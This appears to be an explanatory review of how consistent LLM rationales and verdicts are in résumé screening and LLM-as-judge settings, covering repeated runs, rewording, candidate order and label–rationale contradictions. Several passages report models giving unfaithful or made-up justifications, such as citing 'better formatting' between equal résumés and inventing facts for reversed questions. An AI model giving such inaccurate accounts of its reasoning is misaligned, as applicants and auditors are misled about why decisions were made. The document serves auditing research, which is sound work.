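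The study also shows that a model can be consistent without being correct. Given the full scientific paper and detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same verdict on every claim in all three runs, but it labeled only 45 percent of these false claims as incorrect.

In medicine, the licensing-exam experiment by Bolla and colleagues comes closer to a direct test because it compared reasons across runs. The reasons overlapped little, but the experiment used a temperature of 0.7, so random sampling added to the variation.

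*Thought Branches* (2025) asked a model whether to interview a candidate and collected 500 samples of its reasoning for each résumé and each version of the candidate's name. It then grouped similar sentences to find the factors that drove the decision. A study of varying reasons needs this kind of data, but the method also needs verdicts that vary, so the researchers picked eight prompts on which the model gave mixed answers, with an average of 46 percent yes. Some of the difference between the rationales is therefore unavoidable, because a yes and a no need different reasons.

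In their audit of résumé screeners, Roy and colleagues found a case in which the model's decision stayed the same but its reasoning changed. This happened after someone had asked the model to override its decision, so it was not an identical rerun. They also counted new problems in the justifications after such requests. For MiniMax-M3, these appeared in all 42 cases where the decision flipped in the requested direction, but in only 5 of the 491 cases where it did not change. This is mildly reassuring about one model, but the count may not include switches from one accurate reason to another, which the rejected applicant in the ten-run example would care about.

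Lenders need to reproduce the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself, and *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) measures the two separately. It reran 32 real credit applications, a mix of past denials, referrals and approvals, five times per setup on two small Llama models. To measure whether the reasoning is reproduced, it checks whether the recorded trace repeats exactly. This is a strict standard for an audit log, but it doesn't distinguish a trace that changed one word from a trace that cited a different reason for denial.

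### When the verdict moves as well

The verdicts in the human-resources experiment were probably stable because most texts clearly passed or clearly failed. Verdicts vary much more in borderline cases, even with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four language-model judges on Google's cloud platform compare chatbots' answers with a reference answer, ten times per comparison. On 500 difficult user prompts, two runs of the same comparison gave different verdicts 0.13 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The true rates may be higher, because the platform may sometimes have returned a stored verdict instead of running the judge again.

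A flip rate of 5 percent sounds small, but the flips cluster on a minority of items. In a pilot with 50 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 40 of them. On the other ten prompts, two runs disagreed 32.2 percent of the time. The overall rate is the product of the two figures:

0.20 × 0.322 = 0.064, or 6.4 percent

Ayyagari recommends reporting both figures because a judge that is slightly inconsistent on many items can have the same flip rate as one that is very inconsistent on a few.

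Most verdict changes between runs probably come from near-ties. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a judge compared two models that performed almost equally well overall, and rerunning it unchanged altered the outcome on 21.2 percent of prompts. That figure comes from one benchmark and one family of judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has more direct evidence from Jev, a specialized decision model that attaches a probability to each verdict. Over five passes through one test set, Jev changed its verdict at least once on about 3 percent of items, and its average probability on each of those items was within 0.1 of 0.5. Luna, a general-purpose language model, judged 82 items twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71.

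Individual changes like these can cancel out in a total. In Ayyagari's full study, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the same top models in all ten runs. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 twice on 1,131 records for a literature review, with nominally identical settings. The two runs had similar overall accuracy but disagreed on 94 records. Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, 29 passed screening in only one run.

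Such totals don't help a job applicant, who has one application and usually gets one run. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) scored 572 CVs seven times each. The shortlist changed by up to 18 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 30 percent for GPT-6 Luna, partly because their coarse scores produced many ties at the cutoff. Jev's shortlists hardly changed. An employer cannot fix this by setting the temperature to zero, because the two GPT models accept only their default temperature when reasoning is on.

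Commercial hiring software can have the same problem. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes trials of two recruitment platforms, Talenteria and Manatal, in early 2026. The charity set up ten identical job listings and sent the same CV to each under a different candidate name. For a legal officer job, Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. Two of the ten applications would have failed under the pass mark of 6 that the researchers later set. Manatal's scores varied less on a human-written CV for a technologist job, where eight of the ten copies scored 28 percent. But on a CV that ChatGPT had written for the same job, it gave scores as far apart as 55 and 78 percent.

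In Talenteria's automated video interviews, identical scripted answers for the legal officer job scored between 4.9 and 6.0. The researchers used free trial accounts. Talenteria responded that it had since moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5 and updated its scoring. Manatal did not respond.

Both platforms also summarized how well each candidate matched the job. Privacy International found that the wording of these summaries varied between identical candidates, but did not analyze whether the reasons also varied. One Talenteria summary for the legal officer job cited less than three years of relevant experience. That can't explain why one copy of the CV scored 5.5 and another 7.23, because both listed the same experience, though it may be a fair criticism of the CV.

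## Rationales that change when the wording changes

Shergadwala's judges received the same prompt in every run. In practice, the wording often changes, as when a company edits its screening instructions or an applicant rewrites a résumé or adds a paragraph about hobbies to it. If the edit doesn't change the job's requirements or the applicant's qualifications, the reasons for a rejection should stay the same.

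It is hard to test whether rewording a prompt changes a model's rationale, because rationales vary even when the prompt stays the same. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests of models' explanations should separate sensitivity to wording from variation between identical runs. Several of the studies below measure the two together, so they don't show how much of the variation comes from wording.

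### Rewording the instructions

Suppose the company replaces "Reject applicants who lack any required qualification" with "Shortlist only applicants who have every required qualification". Both sentences state the same rule, so a reliable screener should cite the same missing qualifications under either, though its phrasing may differ. If the new instructions also gave experience more weight than the other requirements, the reasons should change.

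The Arena-Hard study, *Behind Aggregate Scores*, shows how to measure the effect of instructions on verdicts. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions, and the study ran each set at least twice at temperature zero. Instructions that put accuracy ahead of helpfulness changed the outcome on 26.9 percent of prompts relative to the default. But two runs of the default instructions already disagreed on 21.2 percent of prompts, and two runs of the accuracy-first instructions disagreed on 19.3 percent. The study subtracts the average of these two rates:

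26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3) / 2 ≈ 6.7 percentage points

About three quarters of the apparent effect would therefore have occurred without any change of instructions. Adding a sentence that described the task as coding assistance had an excess effect of 3.8 points. On the prompts that were about coding, the estimated excess was 2.2 points, and the true value could be zero. Asking for a verdict without reasoning had an excess effect of 28.2 points, though that change also removed other instructions. None of these is a pure rewording, since each set of instructions asks for something slightly different.

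Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested pure rewordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They gave 25 model judges each item four times, twice in each wording, and compared agreement across wordings with agreement between identical requests. When judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, agreement was 18.1 points lower across wordings than between identical requests. The gap was 5.7 points for checking facts, 4.5 for picking the response people preferred and 3.4 for picking the more relevant passage. Only the gaps for coherence and fact-checking clearly exceeded the paper's 2-point threshold for a meaningful effect after allowing for the similarity of models from the same company. No independent raters checked that the two wordings in each pair asked for the same judgment.

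Their results also show that the subtraction can make an inconsistent model look robust. On the coherence task, Llama 3 8B always gave the same rating when the request was identical, but only 66.8 percent of the time when the wording changed. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating 67.0 percent of the time on identical requests and 61.6 percent across wordings. DeepSeek's loss was 5 points against Llama's 33, even though its ratings agreed less often across wordings, because they already varied so much on identical requests. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions where a judge gives the same rating to identical requests less than 90 percent of the time.

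Translation can have a similar effect. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) gave models the same rule for judging customer-support conversations in Korean or in English. In 36 cases, the customer described an exception to the rule only indirectly. On these cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 applied the literal reading in 78 percent of its verdicts when the rule was in Korean and 65 percent when it was in English. Its verdicts rarely changed when the same request was repeated (kappa 0.97), so variation between runs probably explains little of that gap.

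These three studies compare verdicts rather than reasons. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasons a model gives when asked in 13 different ways for the three factors that most influenced its decision, in tasks such as matching a client with a financial advisor. Twelve of the requests let the model name the factors in its own words, and one made it choose from a fixed list. The fixed list lowered instability, a measure of how much the ranked factors changed between repeated queries, from 0.929 to 0.235 for the advisor task and from 0.858 to 0.240 for rating risky prompts.

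Some of that drop probably comes from vocabulary, since "net worth" and "wealth" can count as different factors when a model chooses its own terms. The list makes rationales easier to compare, but Pawar and colleagues caution that more consistent factors are not evidence that the rationales are faithful.

### Rewording the material under review

A résumé might say "wrote SQL queries for a sales database" or "used SQL to query a sales database". A model that explains its decisions reliably should give the same reasons for both, apart from any words it quotes. An auditor has to check that the paraphrase preserves the facts. If "three years" becomes "several years", the model has less evidence that the applicant meets a three-year requirement, so its reasons can reasonably change.

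The closest test, *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), rearranged the input instead of paraphrasing it. Models chose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and named the one attribute that mattered most. They answered each problem three times in each of four layouts, which varied the order of the attributes and of the options. Pairs of the twelve responses agreed on the option 73.3 percent of the time and on the attribute 62.4 percent of the time.

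These figures imply that at least 15 percent of the pairs that chose the same option named different attributes. Even if every pair that named the same attribute also chose the same option, those pairs would make up only 62.4 / 73.3, or 85 percent, of the pairs with the same choice. Ordinary variation accounts for some of the differences, because the twelve responses include repeated runs of the same layout. The order of the options can also have an effect. Some of the changes may be harmless, because a model that can name only one attribute has to leave out others that mattered almost as much.

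A model's reasoning can also stay nearly the same when its answer flips. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two versions of the prompt. The similarity between the two pieces of reasoning averaged 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the answers matched and 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions. An auditor who relied on text similarity could hardly tell the flipped answers from the matching ones.

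### Adding detail that should not matter

If an applicant's hobbies are irrelevant to the job, a reliable rationale should not mention them or change its reasons because of them. Newer models are fairly good at keeping their answers fixed when given irrelevant information. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models updates that did not affect the correct answer. On the easier problems, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36.2 percent of these updates, while GPT-5.1, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B did so after less than 1 percent.

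An irrelevant detail can affect a model even when its answers are fluent and stable. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on questions from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy and made the reasoning worse, but the models' explanations stayed coherent and their answers stayed consistent across five rounds.

#### Workday's shopping test

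Workday's company post *Are AI Explanations Dependable?* reports that models substantially rewrote their explanations after trivial changes to a user's activity data. Consistency across four models averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. The underlying paper, *RobustExplain* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), used synthetic shopping histories, and Workday acknowledges that the study did not test workplace data.

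Researchers asked language models to explain why a shop recommended a particular item to a user, then altered the user's history and asked for an explanation of the same recommendation. They added random items, shuffled the order of events, added items from categories the user rarely bought, replaced items to simulate a change of interests, or deleted information. With 20 users, five kinds of change and five levels of severity, each model produced 500 pairs of explanations. The models were 2024 versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The largest scored 0.532 and the two smallest 0.492.

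The score combines word overlap (averaging 0.60), keyword overlap (0.48), matching phrases (0.38) and similarity of length (0.71). The 0.60 measures only shared words, though Workday describes it as a sign that the models mostly preserved the meaning. No part of the score measures how many reasons changed.

The paper also reports no comparison between two explanations of the same unaltered history, so it isn't clear how far below normal 0.51 is. This is a serious gap because the score fell only 1.7 percent, from 0.533 after the mildest changes to 0.524 after the most severe. Workday concludes that the models reacted to the presence of a change rather than its size. But the score would also be nearly flat if most of the difference between explanations were ordinary variation.

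Some of the changes were substantial. The simulated change of interests replaced up to half of a user's history, and a good explanation should reflect that. The paper's examples are better evidence that irrelevant detail can enter a rationale. After the researchers added sports items to the history of a user who mostly bought beauty products, the model made the same skincare recommendation but now also cited the user's "active lifestyle preferences" in its explanation.

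#### Changing only the name

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, May 2026) kept each case the same and changed only the person's apparent gender, race, age, religion or a combination of these, mostly through the name. Veldanda wrote 80 scenarios, 20 each for hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgment, and gave them to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B, which produced 400 pairs of explanations. Each prompt stated the decision, which was the same for both people in a pair, and asked the model only to explain it, so the study can't show whether the models would have made the same decision for both people.

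Eight automatic measures compared the two explanations in each pair. Veldanda reports the size of the gaps as Cohen's d, here the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps:

| Measure | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| Reading level | 0.856 |
| Hedging words | 0.810 |
| Share of specialist terms | 0.774 |
| Number of distinct points | 0.771 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.675 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.590 |
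| Difference from an explanation of the opposite decision | 0.573 |
| Length in words | 0.457 |

By the usual convention, these d values range from small to large effects, but they don't show that the names caused the gaps. Veldanda ignored the direction of each gap, so any variation produces a positive average. If the names had no effect and the differences were normally distributed noise, d would be √(2/π) / √(1 − 2/π), or about 1.32, which is higher than every value in the table. The models ran at temperature zero, which reduces such noise but doesn't eliminate it, and the study didn't rerun prompts with the same name to measure how much remained.

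The signed differences are more informative. Explanations for people with Muslim names made 1.55 fewer distinct points on average than those for people with Christian names, though this comparison used only eight scenarios. Explanations for women were 17.3 words longer than those for men. Four of the 25 signed comparisons, none of them by race, were significant at the 0.05 level, when chance alone would produce about one. These results give some reason to suspect unequal explanations, but the evidence is much weaker than the table suggests.

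The average gap in length also varied by model, at 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. In some pairs, Qwen3 wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other, which matters to the person who gets the short version, whatever the cause. Veldanda also tried telling Qwen3 and GPT-OSS to ignore personal characteristics or to explain every case equally well. Neither instruction significantly reduced the gaps in length, tone or style. Veldanda suggests that training built these gaps into the models, but ordinary variation would also persist despite such instructions.

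### Comparing agreement within and between wordings

A test of wording effects on rationales needs several runs for each wording. An auditor writes a few paraphrases of the prompt, has people confirm that they ask for the same thing, and runs each one perhaps ten times on the same résumé. Runs with a different verdict go into a separate count. The auditor then extracts the reason sets and computes two averages. W is the mean Jaccard overlap between pairs of rationales from the same wording, and B is the mean overlap between pairs from different wordings. The effect of wording is

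W − B

In the ten-run résumé case, the reasons were missing SQL (A), too little experience (B) and no degree (C). Suppose the company rewords its prompt and runs it ten more times, and the model again rejects the applicant every time:

| Reasons cited | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 5 | 2 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 |
| B only | 2 | 6 |
| C only | 1 | 0 |

The mean overlap is 0.42 within the original wording and 0.56 within the new one, so W, their average, is 0.49. The mean overlap between the wordings, B, is 0.41, so the effect of rewording is just 0.08. Most of the disagreement also occurs when the wording stays the same, so an auditor who saw only B could overestimate the effect of rewording.

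The average can also hide a change that matters to the applicant. SQL appears in seven of the original rationales and four of the new ones, while experience goes from four to eight. The applicant would usually be told about SQL under the original wording and about experience under the new one. The auditor should therefore report how often each reason appears under each wording. These rates also help when identical runs rarely agree. Rationales seldom reach the 90 percent agreement that Bellibatlu and colleagues require for verdicts, and if W is only 0.05, rewording can't lower agreement by more than 0.05. With enough runs, a shift in how often a reason appears is still visible.

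Ten runs per wording are too few to show whether wording matters for one applicant. If it made no difference, a gap as large as four against eight would still occur about one time in six. The auditor needs many résumés and should treat each as one unit when estimating uncertainty, because runs on the same résumé are not independent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two wordings of a judge's prompt 20 times each and found that the majority verdicts differed on several questions. But it used only ten questions, and one of the prompts added step-by-step instructions.

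Tests of irrelevant detail should also compare two equally meaningless changes. *Jagged Judges* (2026) ran judges ten times on an identical prompt and ten times with a different random string of 64 characters added to the system message, to see how much they varied when nothing meaningful changed. A name test could similarly compare two men's names as well as a man's and a woman's. If the explanations differ as much in the first comparison as in the second, the difference reflects the model's sensitivity to any change of name, not to gender.

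## Candidate order in side-by-side comparisons

A model that compares two résumés has to read one first, though the order has no bearing on which candidate is better. A *position effect* is a change in the verdict or its rationale caused only by the order of the items. It can determine which candidate the model picks, and the model then has to justify that choice in its rationale.

In pairwise screening, the model reads a job description and two résumés and picks the stronger candidate, sometimes with the option of a tie. In listwise screening, it reads several résumés and ranks them. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, give two reasons to have the model read résumés together instead of scoring each one alone. A company doesn't have to resend the job description with every résumé, and the model can weigh the candidates against each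 other.

A company can also rank a whole pool of candidates from pairwise choices. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* explains that this requires choices that fit into one order. If a model always picks the résumé it reads first and sees the pairs A–B, B–C and C–A, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so no candidate ranks first.

### The swap test

The usual check is to show the model candidates A and B in both orders, with everything else the same. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls a change of winner a *position flip*. If the model cannot declare a tie, each pair has four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented.

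| Winner when A comes first | Winner when B comes first | Same position both times? | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | No | 35 |
| B | B | No | 25 |
| A | B | Yes, first | 30 |
| B | A | Yes, second | 10 |

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) counts an item as decided by position if the model picks the same position in both orders. In the table, 40 of the 100 pairs (30 + 10) meet this definition.

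Many studies instead report how often the model picks the first item, which is 60 percent here. This rate doesn't show how many pairs flipped. If the model had favored the first position in 20 of the 40 flipped pairs and the second position in the other 20, it would have picked the first item half the time, even though the order still decided 40 percent of the pairs.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), model judges decided each legal dispute twice, with the parties and their arguments in opposite orders. Reversing the order changed the winner in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the judge. Eight judges significantly favored one position, but a steady position preference did not account for all of the changes.

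The share of pairs decided by position also includes ordinary variation between runs. A model that chose at random would pick the same position in both orders for half of all pairs. As with tests of wording, an auditor should therefore also repeat each order unchanged and count how often the winner changes.

### How the merits change with the winner

Suppose a job requires SQL and three years of experience. Candidate A knows SQL but has two years of experience, and candidate B has four years but doesn't know SQL. The model picks whichever candidate is listed first, citing SQL if it picks A and experience if it picks B. Both rationales are accurate and neither mentions the order, so a recruiter who sees only one of them has no reason to doubt it.

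When the winner changes, the rationales have to differ, because reasons for choosing A don't support choosing B. In the example, the model changes which requirement counts most. It could also change how it describes the candidates. If it says that whichever candidate wins has the stronger SQL background, at least one rationale is false.

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* found that models sometimes gave false reasons for choosing between equally qualified candidates. In some cases, they acknowledged that the two were equal and then cited "better formatting", although the résumés had similar formatting. The study randomized the order of the résumés, so it's unclear whether position affected these choices.

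### Position effects in hiring tests

Roy and colleagues ran swap tests on résumés whose relative strength they knew in advance. For each of 14 jobs, they wrote a baseline résumé that showed only the required qualifications. They then made seven weaker versions by removing one to three of these qualifications and seven stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. This gave 210 résumés. In a check with human experts, about 80 percent of 186 judgments agreed with the intended order.

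The study covered four open-weight models (which anyone can download and run): MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model was called 20 times per résumé at temperature zero. In the pairwise test, a model could pick either candidate or declare a tie.

All four models chose the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. The paper reports "58% more" for Nemotron and "45% more" for DeepSeek. Both of these models chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first.

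Roy and colleagues do not say whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases, and both readings fit their other results. If they are percentage points, Nemotron chose the stronger résumé at most 42 percent of the time when it was listed first, because the rate when it was listed second cannot exceed 100 percent. If they are relative increases, the gap is smaller. For example, a rate of 45 percent when listed first would become 71 percent when listed second. That 26-point gap would still be a large effect for pairs built to have a clear winner.

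They also conclude that, for these two models, when the weaker résumé came second, it was more likely to win than the stronger one. That does not follow from the reported figures, because the models could also declare a tie. A model that picked the stronger résumé 45 percent of the time might have picked the weaker one 30 percent of the time and called the rest ties.

In the listwise test, the models compared four résumés in all 24 possible orders. They were most likely to choose the strongest résumé, but that likelihood was highest when it was listed last and fell as it moved toward the top.

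### Which position models favor

Other studies found the opposite preference. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of closely matched CVs for 70 professions. The models picked the CV listed first in 63.5 percent of about 30,700 decisions. Twenty-one models significantly favored the first position and one favored the second. Rozado does not report how often swapping two CVs changed the winner, but the 63.5 percent rate implies that it would for at least 27 percent of pairs (2 × 63.5 − 100).

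Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found a much smaller advantage for the first position in five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models ranked sets of four applications for jobs, loans or medical triage and could declare ties. The application listed first gained 0.11 of a place on average, equivalent to moving up one place in about one ranking in nine. This was larger than any effect of race they measured in the rankings, though the difference could be due to chance.

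Žatuchin reanalyzed an experiment in which models chose between a human's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film, and found that models favored the first text in some runs and the second in others. Across 27 runs, position decided the choice for 8 to 84 percent of items, with a median of 40 percent. Llama 3.1 70B picked the first text 92 percent of the time in one run, and GPT-3.5 picked it only 11 percent of the time in another. Some of this is probably ordinary variation, but in 18 of the 27 runs the models chose the model-written text at significantly different rates depending on its position. The models are old, and they were not choosing between job candidates.

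| Study | Items compared | Position favored |
|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | Résumés of known relative strength | Last |
| Rozado | Closely matched CVs | First, for 21 of 22 models |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Four applications, ties allowed | First, slightly |
| Žatuchin | Human and model descriptions of one item | First or second, depending on the run |

These studies used different models, prompts and materials, so they do not show why the direction varies. Position may have a different effect when candidates are closely matched, since Rozado's CVs were similar in quality while Roy and colleagues built theirs to differ.

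Du and Liu distinguish position bias from token bias, a preference for certain labels such as "A". When Rozado replaced names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose Candidate A 52.3 percent of the time, even though each résumé pair appeared in both orders. If a screener always labels the first résumé "A", a swap test measures both biases together.

A company therefore can't assume that its screener favors a particular position. It has to test its own model and prompt, and one test may not be enough. In Žatuchin's data, GPT-3.5 picked the first film summary 11 percent of the time in one run and 49 percent in another run of the same comparison on the same day.

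### Few studies record the reasons under both orders

Few studies seem to have recorded which merits a model cites in each candidate order. Rozado collected long explanations of the models' choices but used GPT-4o-mini only to extract the winner's name from each one. Roy and colleagues checked stated reasons in their tests of override requests, but not in the swapped pairs. Freedman and Toni recorded the deciding attribute, but their agreement figures combine changes in option order with changes in attribute order.

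The closest method comes from Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, who tested source labels instead of order. Model judges compared two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older extraction program. The texts stayed the same, while the labels were absent, correct, swapped or replaced by a meaningless badge. For pairs on which the verdict did not change, they measured how far the explanation moved between the unlabeled and the swapped condition:

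δ = (1 − cos) / 2

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the two explanations' embeddings. They also measured whether the wording moved toward the source that the false labels favored. They report that labels and badges substantially influenced the judges' rationales.

An auditor could treat order as the cue in the same way, but would need to include the pairs on which the winner changes, since the merits the model cites must change there too. Extracting the merits cited for each candidate in each order would also be more informative than comparing embeddings. If the model lists A's SQL as a strength when A wins, the auditor can check whether it still does when B wins.

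### Reversed questions

Factual questions make this kind of shift easier to check, because only one answer is right. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models questions such as whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. A model that gives the same answer to both contradicts itself.

They built 4,834 such pairs and collected ten step-by-step answers to each question from 15 models. To exclude random mistakes, they counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

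- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned toward yes or no by at least 5 percentage points.
- The version it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49 percent of pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest when it could reason at length first, with two pairs (0.04 percent). Its rate rose slightly when the researchers raised its reasoning allowance from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. With the larger allowance, the model made up reasons to answer yes or no to some questions that it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

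In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. In 200 runs of each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

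This switch in standards resembles praising SQL skills when the candidates appear in one order and experience when they appear in the other. In other cases, the models changed the facts, for example by giving the same film different release dates.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a question's wording may instead affect which facts the model recalls, and that those facts then lead to the answer. They think rationalization is more likely, partly because they found what they describe as preliminary evidence that some of the bias is detectable in the models' internal activity before the reasoning begins.

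The parallel with hiring is also imperfect because reversing a question changes what the model has to answer, and the bias was toward the word "yes" or "no" rather than toward a position in the order. But comparing candidates may leave more room for rationalization, because a model can shift its emphasis between real qualifications without stating anything false.

### Averaging, reweighting and ties

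The simplest remedy is to run both orders and average the results. If a model gives candidate A an 80 percent chance of winning when A comes first and 40 percent when A comes second, the average is 60 percent. If it always picks the first candidate, the average is 50 percent for each candidate.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets such a 50–50 result as indifference. On this view, a model that has no preference but must choose picks by position. In support, the study found that averaging both orders improved predictions of held-out choices. It also found that order effects become rarer in larger models.

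This interpretation fits Rozado's closely matched CVs better than the audit by Roy and colleagues, in which one résumé was deliberately stronger. If a model is indifferent between a candidate who meets the requirements and one who doesn't, averaging over both orders removes the advantage of position, but the model still fails to identify the better candidate.

Averaging also makes real preferences look weaker. In Žatuchin's data, position decided Llama 3.1 70B's choice for 72 percent of the items. The model preferred its own product descriptions to human ones for 83 percent of the rest, but its overall rate was only 63 percent because the items decided by position pulled the average toward 50 percent.

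The number of runs needed to cover every order is another limit. Two candidates need two runs, but four need 24 and ten need more than 3.6 million. Rotating the list so that each candidate appears once in each position needs only as many runs as there are candidates, although it doesn't cover every order. Du and Liu describe repeating the query with the list shuffled at random and combining the results. Shuffling just once gives every candidate the same chance at each position, but the result still depends on one random order.

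*Will the Judge Flip?* describes a way to avoid running every comparison in both orders. Simple classifiers used four judges' internal activations from a single run of each comparison to predict which verdicts would flip if the order were reversed. These predictions were better than those based on other information, including the judge's choice. A company could rerun only the pairs whose verdicts were predicted to flip, but it would need access to the model's internals.

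Reweighting corrects the model's probabilities. Du and Liu describe a method called PriDe, which estimates a model's prior preference for each label and removes it. The same idea can be applied to positions by dividing each probability by the model's usual preference for that position. Suppose a model picks the first candidate 65 percent of the time overall, and gives the first candidate a 60 percent chance in one comparison:

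(0.60 / 0.65) / (0.60 / 0.65 + 0.40 / 0.35) ≈ 0.45

The correction makes the second candidate the winner. It works only if the bias is stable, and Žatuchin's GPT-3.5 runs suggest that it isn't always. It also requires the model's probabilities, and Du and Liu warn that the most probable first token often doesn't match the answer the model gives in its full text.

A third option is to allow ties, either by letting the model declare them or by counting every position flip as one. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties because position is the only systematic influence when a model is forced to rank identical applications. The models they tested tied every set of applications that differed only in a name or an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. They never tied sets that differed in quality, but the application listed first still had a small advantage overall. The models usually recognized the near-identical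 sets as bias tests, so they may not behave the same way with real applicants.

A model may declare too many ties. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, a median of 93 percent of models' failures to pick the clearly better candidate were refusals to choose. Llama 3.3 70B picked the better candidate only 44 to 50 percent of the time when the two differed by a single qualification, mostly because it declined to choose. The study argues that declining is still better than wrongly rejecting a qualified candidate, though it means more work for human reviewers. At Žatuchin's median flip rate, a company that treated every flip as a tie would send 40 percent of comparisons to a person.

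### Which rationale to keep

None of these remedies determines which rationale the company should record. If the model favors A in both orders, the company has two rationales for A, which may cite different merits, as rationales from repeated runs do. If the orders disagree, it has one rationale for each candidate. Suppose the averaged probability then favors A, and the company files the rationale that praised A's SQL. That rationale may be accurate about A, but the file omits that the model chose B in the other order and praised B's experience.

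Reweighting can leave the company with no usable rationale. In the example above, the model chose the first candidate and explained why, but the correction made the second candidate the winner. A new rationale from a model would only justify a result that the software had already reached. Models readily write such justifications, as they did in Veldanda's experiment. A tie causes the same problem, because whoever breaks it needs a reason that the model did not provide.

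The most complete record would include both rationales, the candidate order used for each, and the rule that combined the results. An auditor could use it to reconstruct the decision. It would be less useful to the rejected candidate, because it would show that the model had produced good reasons for choosing either person.

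## Rationales that contradict the verdict they accompany

A single output is inconsistent when its rationale supports one outcome and its label states another. Finding this doesn't require comparing outputs, as it does with repeated runs, rewording and reordering. For example, the résumé screener might write that an applicant knows SQL, has four years of experience and holds a computing degree, then return "reject", or write that the applicant lacks all three, then return "shortlist". The rationale can also be too vague to support either label, as in "The candidate has relevant strengths but some gaps."

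If software acts on the label, it rejects the applicant in the first case, and a recruiter who later reads the file can't tell whether the label or the text is wrong. In résumé screening, Roy and colleagues found that a model's stated reasons can change, and conflict with its decision, even when the decision stays the same.

### How a label and its text come apart

A model generates the label and the rationale one token at a time, and no step checks that they agree. Whichever comes first influences the other but does not determine it. In the earlier example of a single-token verdict, "reject" had a logit 5 higher than "shortlist", so the model still picks "shortlist" in about 0.7 percent of runs at a temperature of 1. The résumé lacks SQL in those runs too, and the rationale after the "shortlist" label may well mention that.

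Fixed output formats add to the problem because they require a label even when the evidence is mixed. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), models checked answers to medical and scientific questions against one criterion at a time. The standard prompt required an explanation and a verdict of true or false, and it told the model to answer false if any part of the criterion was unmet. An explanation could therefore praise most of an answer and still be consistent with a verdict of false.

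Some of their criteria also described faults, such as "Is overly verbose", so marking one true counts against the answer. A model that writes that an answer is concise and then marks this criterion true contradicts itself, perhaps only because it used "true" to signal approval. The prompt included worked examples to prevent this.

Scores are less closely tied to the explanations that accompany them. The scoring version of the prompt defined 0 as no match, 10 as full satisfaction and everything between as partial satisfaction, so an explanation that an answer "covers the main risk but omits the dosage" could reasonably accompany a 4 or a 7.

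Long rationales may also contradict the verdict, since they have more room to raise points against it. The evidence for this is mixed. Mikhailov and colleagues found that rationales were about twice as long when a model judged one criterion per call instead of five (65 words versus 33), but the longer rationales matched their verdicts about as often as the shorter ones.

### Contradictions in code review

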